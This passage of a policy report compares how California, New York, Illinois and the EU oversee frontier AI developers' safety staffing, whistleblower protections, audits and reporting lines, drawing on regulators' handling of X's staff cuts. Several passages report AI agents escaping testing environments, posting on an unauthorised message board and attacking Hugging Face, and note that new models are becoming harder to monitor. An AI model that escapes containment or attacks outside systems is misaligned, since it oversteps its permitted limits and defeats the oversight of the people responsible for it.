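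The employee has to tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. A researcher at an outside nonprofit does not qualify. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October were probably covered employees, but their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would be hard to fit under this law or the federal whistleblower bill.

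Korbak's internal objections to METR's limited access might give him a better argument. If he raised them with a manager, and had reasonable cause to think they revealed a serious danger or a violation, the law could protect him. He would need to show that the objections probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. That might be difficult if OpenAI gave its reasons only orally, as Korbak says it did.

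Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can make reports anonymously. Anyone who makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

At OpenAI, this partly fills the gap in Bonta's memorandum, because an anonymous report should reach Kolter when it reaches the company's directors, though it might reach him late. If someone had used the channel in late May 2026 to report the agent on the unauthorised message board, the company could have waited until August, after the attack on Hugging Face, to tell the directors.

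Legislators removed contractors from the protection before the final vote, although a developer can use them for some of its testing. The protection also excludes engineers outside the safety teams. As Kodama and Chen point out, another section of the Labor Code protects every employee in California who reports a breach of the law, but it would not help an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

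The law may also produce a count of safety staff, apparently by accident. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. If it sends written notices, it must make sure that every covered employee acknowledges receipt, so it will have a dated list of everyone it considers responsible for critical risks. Bonta could ask for the lists from two successive years and compare them, though he would learn little this way about a company that posts a notice instead.

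From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. These summaries may at least show whether safety staff are using the law.

### New York: more detail, and a regulator that can add questions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) covers the same ten subjects as California's law, including internal governance, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that reused a vague paragraph written for California would be taking a risk in New York. How much detail is enough will depend on the regulator and the courts.

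The regulator will be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law requires the office to report to the superintendent who runs the department, but lets developers choose their own reporting lines.

Every large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and update it when something material changes. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three people who can answer official questions. It does not have to list safety staff, and the three contacts could all be lawyers.

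The office may write rules that add reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would serve safety and transparency. The law's examples include information about what happened after a critical incident but not staff numbers. The list is not exhaustive, so a rule requiring developers to report the size of their safety teams each year seems possible without a new law. Developers would probably object that team size was never part of what was agreed, and they could point out that legislators listed the contents of the disclosure statement and left out staffing.

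The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so safety staff in New York must rely on the state's general employment law.

### Illinois: an auditor who may look inside

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *SB 53* (2025), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed amendments that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law has no such requirement. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent to the Illinois rule (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

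From 1 January 2028, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks, model reports and false statements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to describe any material departures from those rules and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out.

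That phrase is the closest the three laws come to covering reporting lines. "Designation" is easy to check, since the company either has a named person in charge or does not. To judge "empowerment", an auditor has to find out what that person can do, including whether the head of safety can stop a release and has ever tried to, and whether she has a budget or borrows people from the head of research.

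The Act does not mention staffing records, but it gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted copies of whatever the company has published. Organisation charts, job descriptions and records of overruled objections seem necessary for judging whether a senior manager has real power, so an auditor should be able to insist on them. The case for headcounts is weaker. An auditor could argue that a head of safety with three staff is not empowered in any useful sense, but the company could answer that the law concerns senior people and their authority, not how many work under them. The auditor would probably win that argument if the framework's tests were running late, but might well lose if they were all done on time.

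Another limit is that auditors have a right to see materials but no express right to interview staff, who are the people most likely to know whether the chart matches what happens in practice. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. It also chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

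The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for the report itself, the company may still redact trade secrets and security details. So an auditor could see staff numbers that the attorney general does not.

Illinois also protects safety staff. The engrossed text, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, had much the same rules on reprisals and anonymous reporting channels as California's law. But it left out California's requirement that the developer prove a dismissal was legitimate.

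### California's auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who counts as a competent AI auditor, but not on who must hire one. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second bill as law. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

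SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire an auditor, but it gives them a mild incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The audit would examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which could include its governance practices under SB 53 if the company wanted them examined.

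California requires verification organisations to report every year any changes to their governance policies or funding that affect their independence, but it does not require the same of the developers they would verify.

### Who decides and who advises

The laws let companies choose the wording of their frameworks, so how much an outsider learns depends on what each company writes. The frameworks that four large developers published in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, differed considerably on who made the final decision. At OpenAI, top management decided, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to ensure that the company followed its policy, and required both to inform the board.

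Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous model would go to internal councils "such as" its AGI Safety Council, but the framework did not specify which council would decide. Meta's framework, from the same month, mentioned senior decision-makers and a central review process but gave no titles.

Companies revise these documents often, so an investigator would need the version in force on the day in question. The differences between them matter more now that a company can be fined for breaching its framework. If the framework names an officer who resigns and isn't replaced, the company will soon be unable to follow its own procedure and could be fined. A company whose framework refers only to senior decision-makers can lose almost anyone without breaching it.

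Public accounts of OpenAI's Preparedness team do not suggest that the company changed the roles of the advisory group, the managers or the board committee when it divided the team's work in July 2026. If its framework fixed only those roles, the company could also reorganise everyone below them without publishing anything.

### A team cut in half

Suppose a developer's framework promises that "a dedicated team tests every new model for dangerous abilities" and that a committee reviews the results before release. In March 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, the developer cuts the team from forty people to twenty without changing the framework.

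The duty to publish and justify a change does not apply in any of the three states, because the company has not modified its framework. The laws define a framework as the "technical and organizational protocols" that a company has documented. A critic could argue that a cut this deep changes the organisation, but it changes nothing the company has to publish unless the company had written down the number forty.

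The company still complies with its framework if the twenty people test every model. If they skip one, it has broken its promise, and an attorney general could seek a fine in any of the three states. The case is harder if the team runs every test but spends two days on each instead of two weeks, because "tests every new model" is still true. An attorney general might argue that the company no longer has governance practices that "ensure implementation", as the ninth subject puts it, but the law only requires the company to describe its approach to such practices and then follow the description. That claim would be weak without evidence that the shorter tests had missed something. None of the three laws requires a company to have enough staff to do the work properly, whereas the European code of practice commits its signatories to resource their risk teams appropriately.

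The ban on false statements covers only what the company says. Suppose it releases a model in May and writes in the accompanying report that its team carried out the same evaluations as the year before. If the team dropped some, that is a false statement about following the framework. After a 50% cut, a claim that the company has "maintained its investment in safety" would be riskier still, though it might be fair if the company had spent the savings on automated testing. Saying nothing about the cut is probably safe, because the old framework's sentence about a dedicated team, still on the website, is true as long as such a team exists.

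New York's version gives an attorney general slightly stronger grounds for a case. A framework that describes governance "in detail" is more likely to include a statement that the staffing cut makes false, such as a promise that two people independently check every result. The state's new office could also have written a rule requiring staffing figures by then.

The remaining twenty could report the cut, at least in California and Illinois, if they had reasonable cause to believe that it had created a specific and substantial danger or led the company to break the law. Being overworked would not be enough. A tester who knew that the team had stopped checking whether models would help with biological weapons would have a much stronger case. The twenty who lost their jobs are less certain to be protected, because the law covers an "employee" and they no longer are one. But if one of them had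 reported a danger in February, she could argue that the company chose her for the cut because of that report.

In Illinois, an auditor would arrive within the year. The auditor would not have to list the cut as a departure from the Act's requirements, because the cut alone is not one. The auditor could still mention it when assessing internal controls, particularly if the head of the team had warned that twenty people were too few and nobody above her had acted. If the head kept her title, powers and committee seat, a cautious auditor might find the controls adequate and not mention the cut. A critical report could come out as late as 2029, and the company may have reorganised the team again by then.

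## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union regulates many of the same companies as the three US states, and its rules cover how they organise themselves in more depth. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money and computing power. They must also tell the regulator what resources their testing teams had. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information and impose fines. By 4 December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside testing and attacks by their agents, but there is no public sign that it had asked how either company staffs its safety work.

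### The duties and the code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". This is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will lead to large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

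Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties, none of which concern staff, took effect in August 2025, with a transitional period for older models.

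Independent experts wrote the code of practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security that a company can follow to show that it meets the Act, although following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

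The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code, and its list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. In 2025 Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the commitment on safety staff, so the commitment applies to xAI as it does to companies that signed the whole code.

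### Who is responsible for what

That commitment is the eighth, on responsibility for systemic risk, and it has three measures. The first, 8.1, requires a company to define four responsibilities and assign them across its levels, from the board down to the operational teams. The code presumes that a large company has done this if it uses the following arrangement and the arrangement suits its risks:

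1. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
2. The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates, and pass parts of that responsibility down to their managers.
3. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and is responsible for risk assessments. This person must not also run research or products.
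4. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the company's precautions are adequate.

The last three items closely follow the three lines of defence. The third item separates the executive who monitors the risks from those who create them. Neither the state laws nor Bonta's memorandum has an equivalent, but the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest online platforms to have a compliance officer who is independent of operations.

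OpenAI may have trouble meeting the third condition. Since July 2026 its safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. If she is also the executive responsible for monitoring systemic risk, OpenAI cannot rely on the presumption. It could still argue that it complies with the code because another arrangement, perhaps involving its Safety Advisory Group, works as well. However, OpenAI may have given the responsibility to an executive outside research. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could find out by asking OpenAI who holds it.

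Even if safety is everyone's job at xAI, as Musk says, the company still has to define who monitors the people building its models.

### People, money, time and culture

Under measure 8.2, a company's management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and computing power to everyone who holds one of these responsibilities. These resources must be "appropriate" to the risks. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

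Under an appendix to the code, teams that test models should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. The code suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The teams also need adequate staffing, computing power, engineering support and time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

Suppose again that a developer halves its testing team and spends two days on each test instead of two weeks. If it has signed the European code, it would have to justify the two days to the AI Office, and it might have had to explain even the original two weeks.

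Measure 8.3 commits companies to promote a healthy risk culture. The code gives seven examples of what this looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
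- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

A company can lack some of these without breaking the code. But several leave evidence that the AI Office could request, such as survey results or a list of internal reports with the company's response to each. If two OpenAI employees did warn executives about poor monitoring, as the New York Times reported, OpenAI's list should include their warning. The code's example on retaliation covers only information given to public authorities, so it would do little for the three researchers OpenAI fired in October.

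### What the AI Office receives

Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework, which must describe how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. They must keep the description up to date, send each new version within five business days, and include a changelog explaining what changed and why.

If a company's framework says that an independent vice president monitors risk, and the company then gives that job to its head of research, the AI Office should receive a dated explanation of the change. A company that described its arrangements more vaguely might not have to update anything. The framework does not have to cover resources or culture in the same way, although METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has headings for both.

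Signatories must also assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or their ability to follow it. The code's examples include serious incidents and near misses but not the loss of staff. A large staff cut could still count if the remaining people could no longer carry out the framework. Signatories must send the AI Office any new version of the framework that results, but they have to send the assessment itself only if the AI Office asks for it.

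The other main document is a model report, which the AI Office should normally have by the time the model goes on the market. The company must explain in the report why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe the access and other resources it gave its internal testing teams. The code lists staffing among the resources these teams need, so the report comes closer to a routine disclosure about safety staff than anything the state laws require. A company might still say only that staffing was "adequate".

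Signatories must update the report after a serious incident or anything else that materially undermines their reasoning. For their most capable models they must also send a new version at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. Officials who insisted on staff numbers could compare them across versions. Companies publish only summaries, which do not have to mention the testing teams, so the public could not make the same comparison.

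The table shows how the code covers the five kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What the code expects | How the AI Office can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | A safety framework; a whistleblower policy as a sign of good culture | Receives the framework; can ask for the rest |
| Named responsibilities | Four responsibilities assigned across the company | Receives a description in the framework |
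| Resources | Appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | Receives a description for testing teams; can ask about others |
| Reporting lines and the power to stop a launch | A monitoring executive who does not run research or products; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Receives some of this in the framework; can ask for the real chain of command |
| Records of decisions and changes | Key decisions on risk; dated changelogs | Receives changelogs and the reasons for each release; can ask for other records |

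### What the Commission can do

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on the companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access to one of its cybersecurity models. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still could not say whether it would get access.

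The Commission can now demand documents and information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order a company to correct a failure or reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far above the maximum for a violation of any of the state laws.

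A request for information from the European Commission is legally binding. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Replying with a list of links, as OpenAI did to Casar, would be risky because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer.

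The Commission may ask for whatever it needs to check that a company is meeting its duties under the Act, so it has to connect a question about staffing to one of those duties. This should be easy when the company has signed the code, because it has offered the code as its way of complying and the code covers staffing.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. An evaluation might reveal a danger that the company's own testers had missed, but the Commission would have to ask for records to find out whether they missed it for lack of time or because a manager had ignored them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026, which cover access to models, the appointment of independent experts, and a company's right to respond before the Commission fines it.

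### The requests of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Officials said at the time that they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally.

The European Commission sent AI companies requests for information in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was using its powers for the first time to demand information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

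Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other covered copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, was the one sent to more than 30 companies. If so, the Commission may have asked far fewer companies about safety than the headlines suggested.

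dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name. Press accounts differ on when the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the attacks themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says it did so in October.

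Euronews also linked the requests to the attacks in mid-October and said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But the subjects Virkkunen listed in that story matched those in the August requests. On 9 November she told journalists in Lisbon that the specific questions about incidents had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Because that is the most precise date and she gave it on the record, the October stories may have been about the earlier requests.

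The later questions cover how many incidents there were, which occurred in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies corrected their practices. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

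None of these accounts mentions the size of a safety team or its place in the company, but the Commission has not published the questions, so they may cover both. OpenAI's explanation of how it had changed its practices would be the part of its reply most relevant to staffing and organisation. A full answer would include whether OpenAI divided up the Preparedness team's work as part of its response to the attack, but the company could probably also answer the question with a list of new technical safeguards.

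The Commission may not have the authority to pursue the attacks. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, because the agents escaped during testing, before release. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official conceded that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The code's commitments cover development before release, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

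On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then have good reason to ask who assessed the risks of the tests, how much time they had and whom they told.

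### The case for and against a number

The code sets no minimum for safety staff, budgets or computing power, so a company could make almost any cut to them and claim that what remained was appropriate. If the AI Office thought twenty testers were too few, it would have to show that twenty was inappropriate for that company's risks, which the company understands much better than any official does.

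Three European policy groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wrote that the EU needs people who can check those claims. Their examples were computing power use and evaluation results, but staffing is just as hard to verify from outside.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum number of staff. A minimum of fifty testers might make no difference to Google but stop Mistral from releasing anything. Companies with larger teams might treat it as permission to shrink them. As companies automate more of their testing, headcount will also become a weaker indicator of its quality. Samwald and colleagues wanted precautions to be proportionate to the risk and allowed for new methods that work as well or better.

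The flexible wording could still constrain companies somewhat if the AI Office compared them. The code defines best practice as the methods that developers accept as the best at the time, and the AI Office receives reports from most of them. If four companies gave their testers a month and a fifth gave them a week, officials could ask the fifth to justify the difference. But they would need figures in the same form from every company, which the code does not require.

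### Companies outside the code

A developer that has not signed the code must still obey the Act, and the Commission has the same powers over it as over signatories. The developer may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It would have to explain how it assesses and reduces risk and persuade the AI Office that its approach works. The AI Office would probably need to ask it more questions, because the developer would not have promised to send the framework or the regular reports described in the code.

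A non-signatory has more room to argue about staffing. It never agreed to give its safety staff appropriate resources or to keep its monitoring executive out of research, and the Act's duties mention neither. The Act's preamble gives accountability and governance processes as examples of ways to manage systemic risk, but a preamble only guides interpretation. To penalise a non-signatory for a weak safety team, the Commission would have to show that the weakness kept the company from testing its models properly, reducing their risks or meeting another duty in the Act.

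The code might still influence the result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations worldwide. If most of a company's competitors give their testers 20 business days, the AI Office could reasonably ask why the company gives only five, whether or not it has signed the code.

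## Staff cuts at X: regulators that did ask for numbers

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022 and cut about half its workforce the following week. Three regulators later asked the company about its staff in far more detail than any authority is known to have asked an AI developer. The FTC asked whether enough people remained to protect users' data. Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked for staff numbers from before and after the takeover, and the European Commission asked about a drop in the number of moderators. None of them appears to have penalised X for the cuts themselves.

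### Moderators and model testers

An outsider can infer less from the size of a safety team at a frontier AI developer than at a social network. A social network's trust and safety teams decide which posts break the rules, answer users' reports of abuse and build the tools that moderators use. This work is constant and high in volume, so a regulator can count the reports and time the replies. A frontier developer's safety team may test only a few models a year. If the developer halves that team, nothing visible may happen until it releases a dangerous model. A small team with good automated tests may also do better than a large one without them.

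The FTC asked mainly about a different group, Twitter's privacy and security staff, who reviewed new products for risks before launch and controlled who could see users' data. Their work is closer to AI safety, and an authority could ask an AI developer almost the same questions: whether the reviews took place, who received the warnings and who was responsible for each safeguard.

### The FTC and the order of 2022

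The FTC could question Twitter easily because of a settlement made before Musk bought the company. In 2011 Twitter accepted an order that barred it from misleading users about how it protected their data. In 2022 the government accused it of breaking that order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order.

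Under the new terms, Twitter had to assess the risks of every new or modified product before launch, control access to its databases and hire an outside assessor. It also had to give the FTC information, records and testimony on request, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). The FTC could therefore ask whether enough people were left to run the programme that the order required, without having to show that the layoffs had made a public claim false.

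The FTC wrote to Twitter within two weeks of the takeover. "We are concerned these staff reductions impact Twitter's ability to protect consumers' information," the agency wrote in one of its November letters, according to Gizmodo. By March 2023 it had sent 12 letters. The Wall Street Journal's *FTC Twitter Investigation Sought Elon Musk’s Internal Communications, Journalist Names* (2023) reported that in these letters the agency demanded detailed information about the layoffs, internal communications relating to Musk, and the names of journalists who had received access to company records.

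The FTC also questioned five former employees under oath. It had to rely on former staff because nearly everyone the company had named as a privacy or data security contact had left before the agency could talk to them, Fortune (2023) reported from the government's filing.

Their most useful testimony was about what Twitter called controls, the individual safeguards that made up its security and privacy programmes. Each was supposed to have an "owner" responsible for operating it. Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, testified that after the departures about half the security controls had no owner. Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, said that about 37% of the privacy controls had no one responsible for them.

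These figures are more informative than the 50% cut in the workforce because they link the missing staff to particular safeguards. Whether a company's most important controls still have owners depends on which people leave as well as how many. A regulator could ask an AI developer for the same list, naming the person responsible for each safeguard in its safety framework and the date they took over.

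The FTC also learned how the reporting line had changed. Kissner, Kieran and the chief compliance officer resigned within days of the first layoffs. They were the last three members of the committee responsible for making Twitter's data policies comply with the order. Seth Wilson, who ran threat management, asked Musk whom staff should now tell about security incidents, and Musk replied, "just go straight to me."

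In theory, that gave the security staff the access to top leadership that many safety teams want. But Musk was also the person demanding faster launches. Kieran testified that Twitter introduced its paid verification service, Twitter Blue, so quickly that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's process. Another former manager said the company had ignored some of the security team's advice on preventing impersonation. Twitter suspended the service the day after it launched, following reports of fake accounts.

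Twitter's outside assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, also ran into trouble. Its main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months. The firm also needed a manager to sign a letter confirming that Twitter had described its programme truthfully, and by February 2023 it doubted that anyone was in a position to sign. It resigned that month. Illinois's AI auditors could face the same problem after a large reorganisation at a company they audit, since they too will depend on insiders who know how the safeguards work.

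This account comes mostly from a document that government lawyers wrote to defeat a motion by X, and it relies on people who had left the company. X accused the FTC of bias and of pressing Ernst & Young towards a negative report. The accusation had some basis, since a partner at the firm testified that FTC staff had said they would be surprised if the assessment found no problems in certain areas. But he did not indicate that this was why the firm had resigned, and FTC staff already knew from Twitter's own information that some controls had no owner.

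### The backlash in Congress

On 7 March 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report whose title accused the FTC of overreaching "to harass Elon Musk's Twitter". They saw no logical reason why an agency concerned with users' privacy needed to "analyse all of Twitter's personnel decisions".

The objection is strongest for staff who did not work with data, such as those who sold advertisements, because the order gave the FTC no obvious reason to ask about them. But Twitter had lost half its employees almost at once, and the agency could hardly tell which departures affected the security programme without learning who had left. A request limited to the people who ran the required safeguards would have been easier to defend and produced most of the useful evidence.

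In a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee (2023), its chairman, Jim Jordan, and Senator Ted Cruz cited a newspaper report that the FTC had asked whether Twitter still had the resources to comply with the order. In April Jordan subpoenaed the FTC. An FTC spokesperson replied that the agency had repeatedly offered to brief his staff, according to MediaPost's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas FTC Over Twitter Probe*. In February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee (2024) told the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, that producing a single document was not enough and raised the possibility of contempt.

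Khan replied a week later in a letter published by the FTC (2024). She wrote that the workforce cuts had significantly affected the teams that protected users' data, and that nobody remained who was responsible for keeping the company's data policies in line with the order. In her view, this made the personnel decisions a compliance matter, especially at a company that had already broken one order.

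Khan also explained what the FTC had learned about the journalists' access. In December 2022 Musk reportedly told staff to give an outsider "full access to everything at Twitter". The company assigned that person a laptop and an internal account, which were meant to carry more privileges than an ordinary employee's. Longtime security employees worried that this could expose private data and violate the order, so they intervened, and the outsiders ended up working with employees who used the systems for them. Khan concluded that Musk's instruction would have violated the order if staff had followed it. She also concluded that the order had worked, because employees had taken steps to protect users. The FTC then dropped that line of inquiry.

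A headcount would have given the FTC a poor idea of what happened here, because the security team had shrunk badly but a few experienced people who knew the rules still prevented a violation. Wilson testified that he had seen a text message from Musk ordering immediate access to certain systems for an executive assistant and the dismissal of "anybody standing in the way". This protection was therefore fragile, since an employee who objected after reading that message would have risked their job. The FTC's order may have helped by giving staff something to cite besides their own judgment. Most safety staff at AI developers have no equivalent.

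X asked a federal court in 2023 to end the order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk. The court rejected the attempt to end the order on 16 November 2023. The FTC's investigation was still open in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). The agency does not appear to have announced any penalty over the staff cuts since then.

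### Australia publishes the numbers

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, can require a company to report on how it meets the government's basic expectations for online safety, even without an earlier settlement. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that a company that ignores the notice risks a civil penalty, and that the regulator can publish a summary of the answers. On 21 June 2023, the Commissioner sent X a notice about online hate that included questions about staffing before and after the takeover.

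eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), which summarises X's answers, gives the reason for asking. After eight years of regulating online safety, the agency had observed that companies with few trust and safety staff may be less able to respond to hate and other harms, which leaves users to protect themselves. The regulator did not claim that any particular number was too low.

X's answers showed that the cuts had fallen very unevenly, according to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*:

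| Type of staff | Reduction since October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff worldwide | About a third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly by X | More than half |
| Public policy staff worldwide | Almost 80% |

If the Commissioner had asked only for the total, she would have learned that X had cut a third of its safety staff, but not that it had lost four in five of its safety engineers. The engineers matter because moderators depend on the tools they build. The separate figure for directly employed moderators is also useful, because a company can replace its own staff with contractors without changing the total. A regulator asking about AI safety would need a similar breakdown. A developer could keep its total steady by hiring people to filter chatbot conversations while losing most of those who test for biological or cyber risks.

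The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, also reported that X's responses to reports of hateful tweets had slowed by 20% since the takeover, according to B&T's *eSafety Commissioner Slams Twitter/X For Creating “Perfect Storm” For Online Hate*. She noted that the slowdown coincided with the cuts to safety staff, but X had also reinstated thousands of banned accounts, some of them banned for hate. The remaining moderators may therefore have had more abuse to deal with, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the job cuts alone.

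Even so, the two sets of figures are more useful together than alone. If X had cut a third of its staff and still answered reports as quickly, it could have argued it had become more efficient. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to response times might be the number of days spent testing each model, or the share of planned tests that staff finished before release. Neither would measure the quality of the tests, but a sharp drop after a staff cut would give a regulator something specific to ask about.

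### European and British rules on who answers to whom

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish staff numbers even if no regulator asks for them. Every six months, they must report how many people moderate content for users in the EU, broken down by official language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

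X's reports gave the European Commission a reason to investigate, because they showed that the company had cut its moderation team by almost 20% between October 2023 and March 2024 and gone from covering 11 EU languages to seven. On 8 May 2024 the Commission demanded details and internal documents about X's moderation resources and gave the company nine days to answer. The Commission warned that it could fine X for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024).

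Officials could compare two reports on the same subject, so the question did not depend on a leak or a resignation letter. The language figures were arguably more revealing than the total, because a moderator who reads only German can do little about threats written in a language that X has stopped covering. Without a standard count like this, the AI Office would find it harder to notice a 20% cut in a testing team.

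Article 41 requires each of these platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the company's management body, such as its board. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks. The company has to tell the regulators who the head is, and can't remove them without the management body's approval. The management body must also ensure that enough resources go to managing the risks the platform creates.

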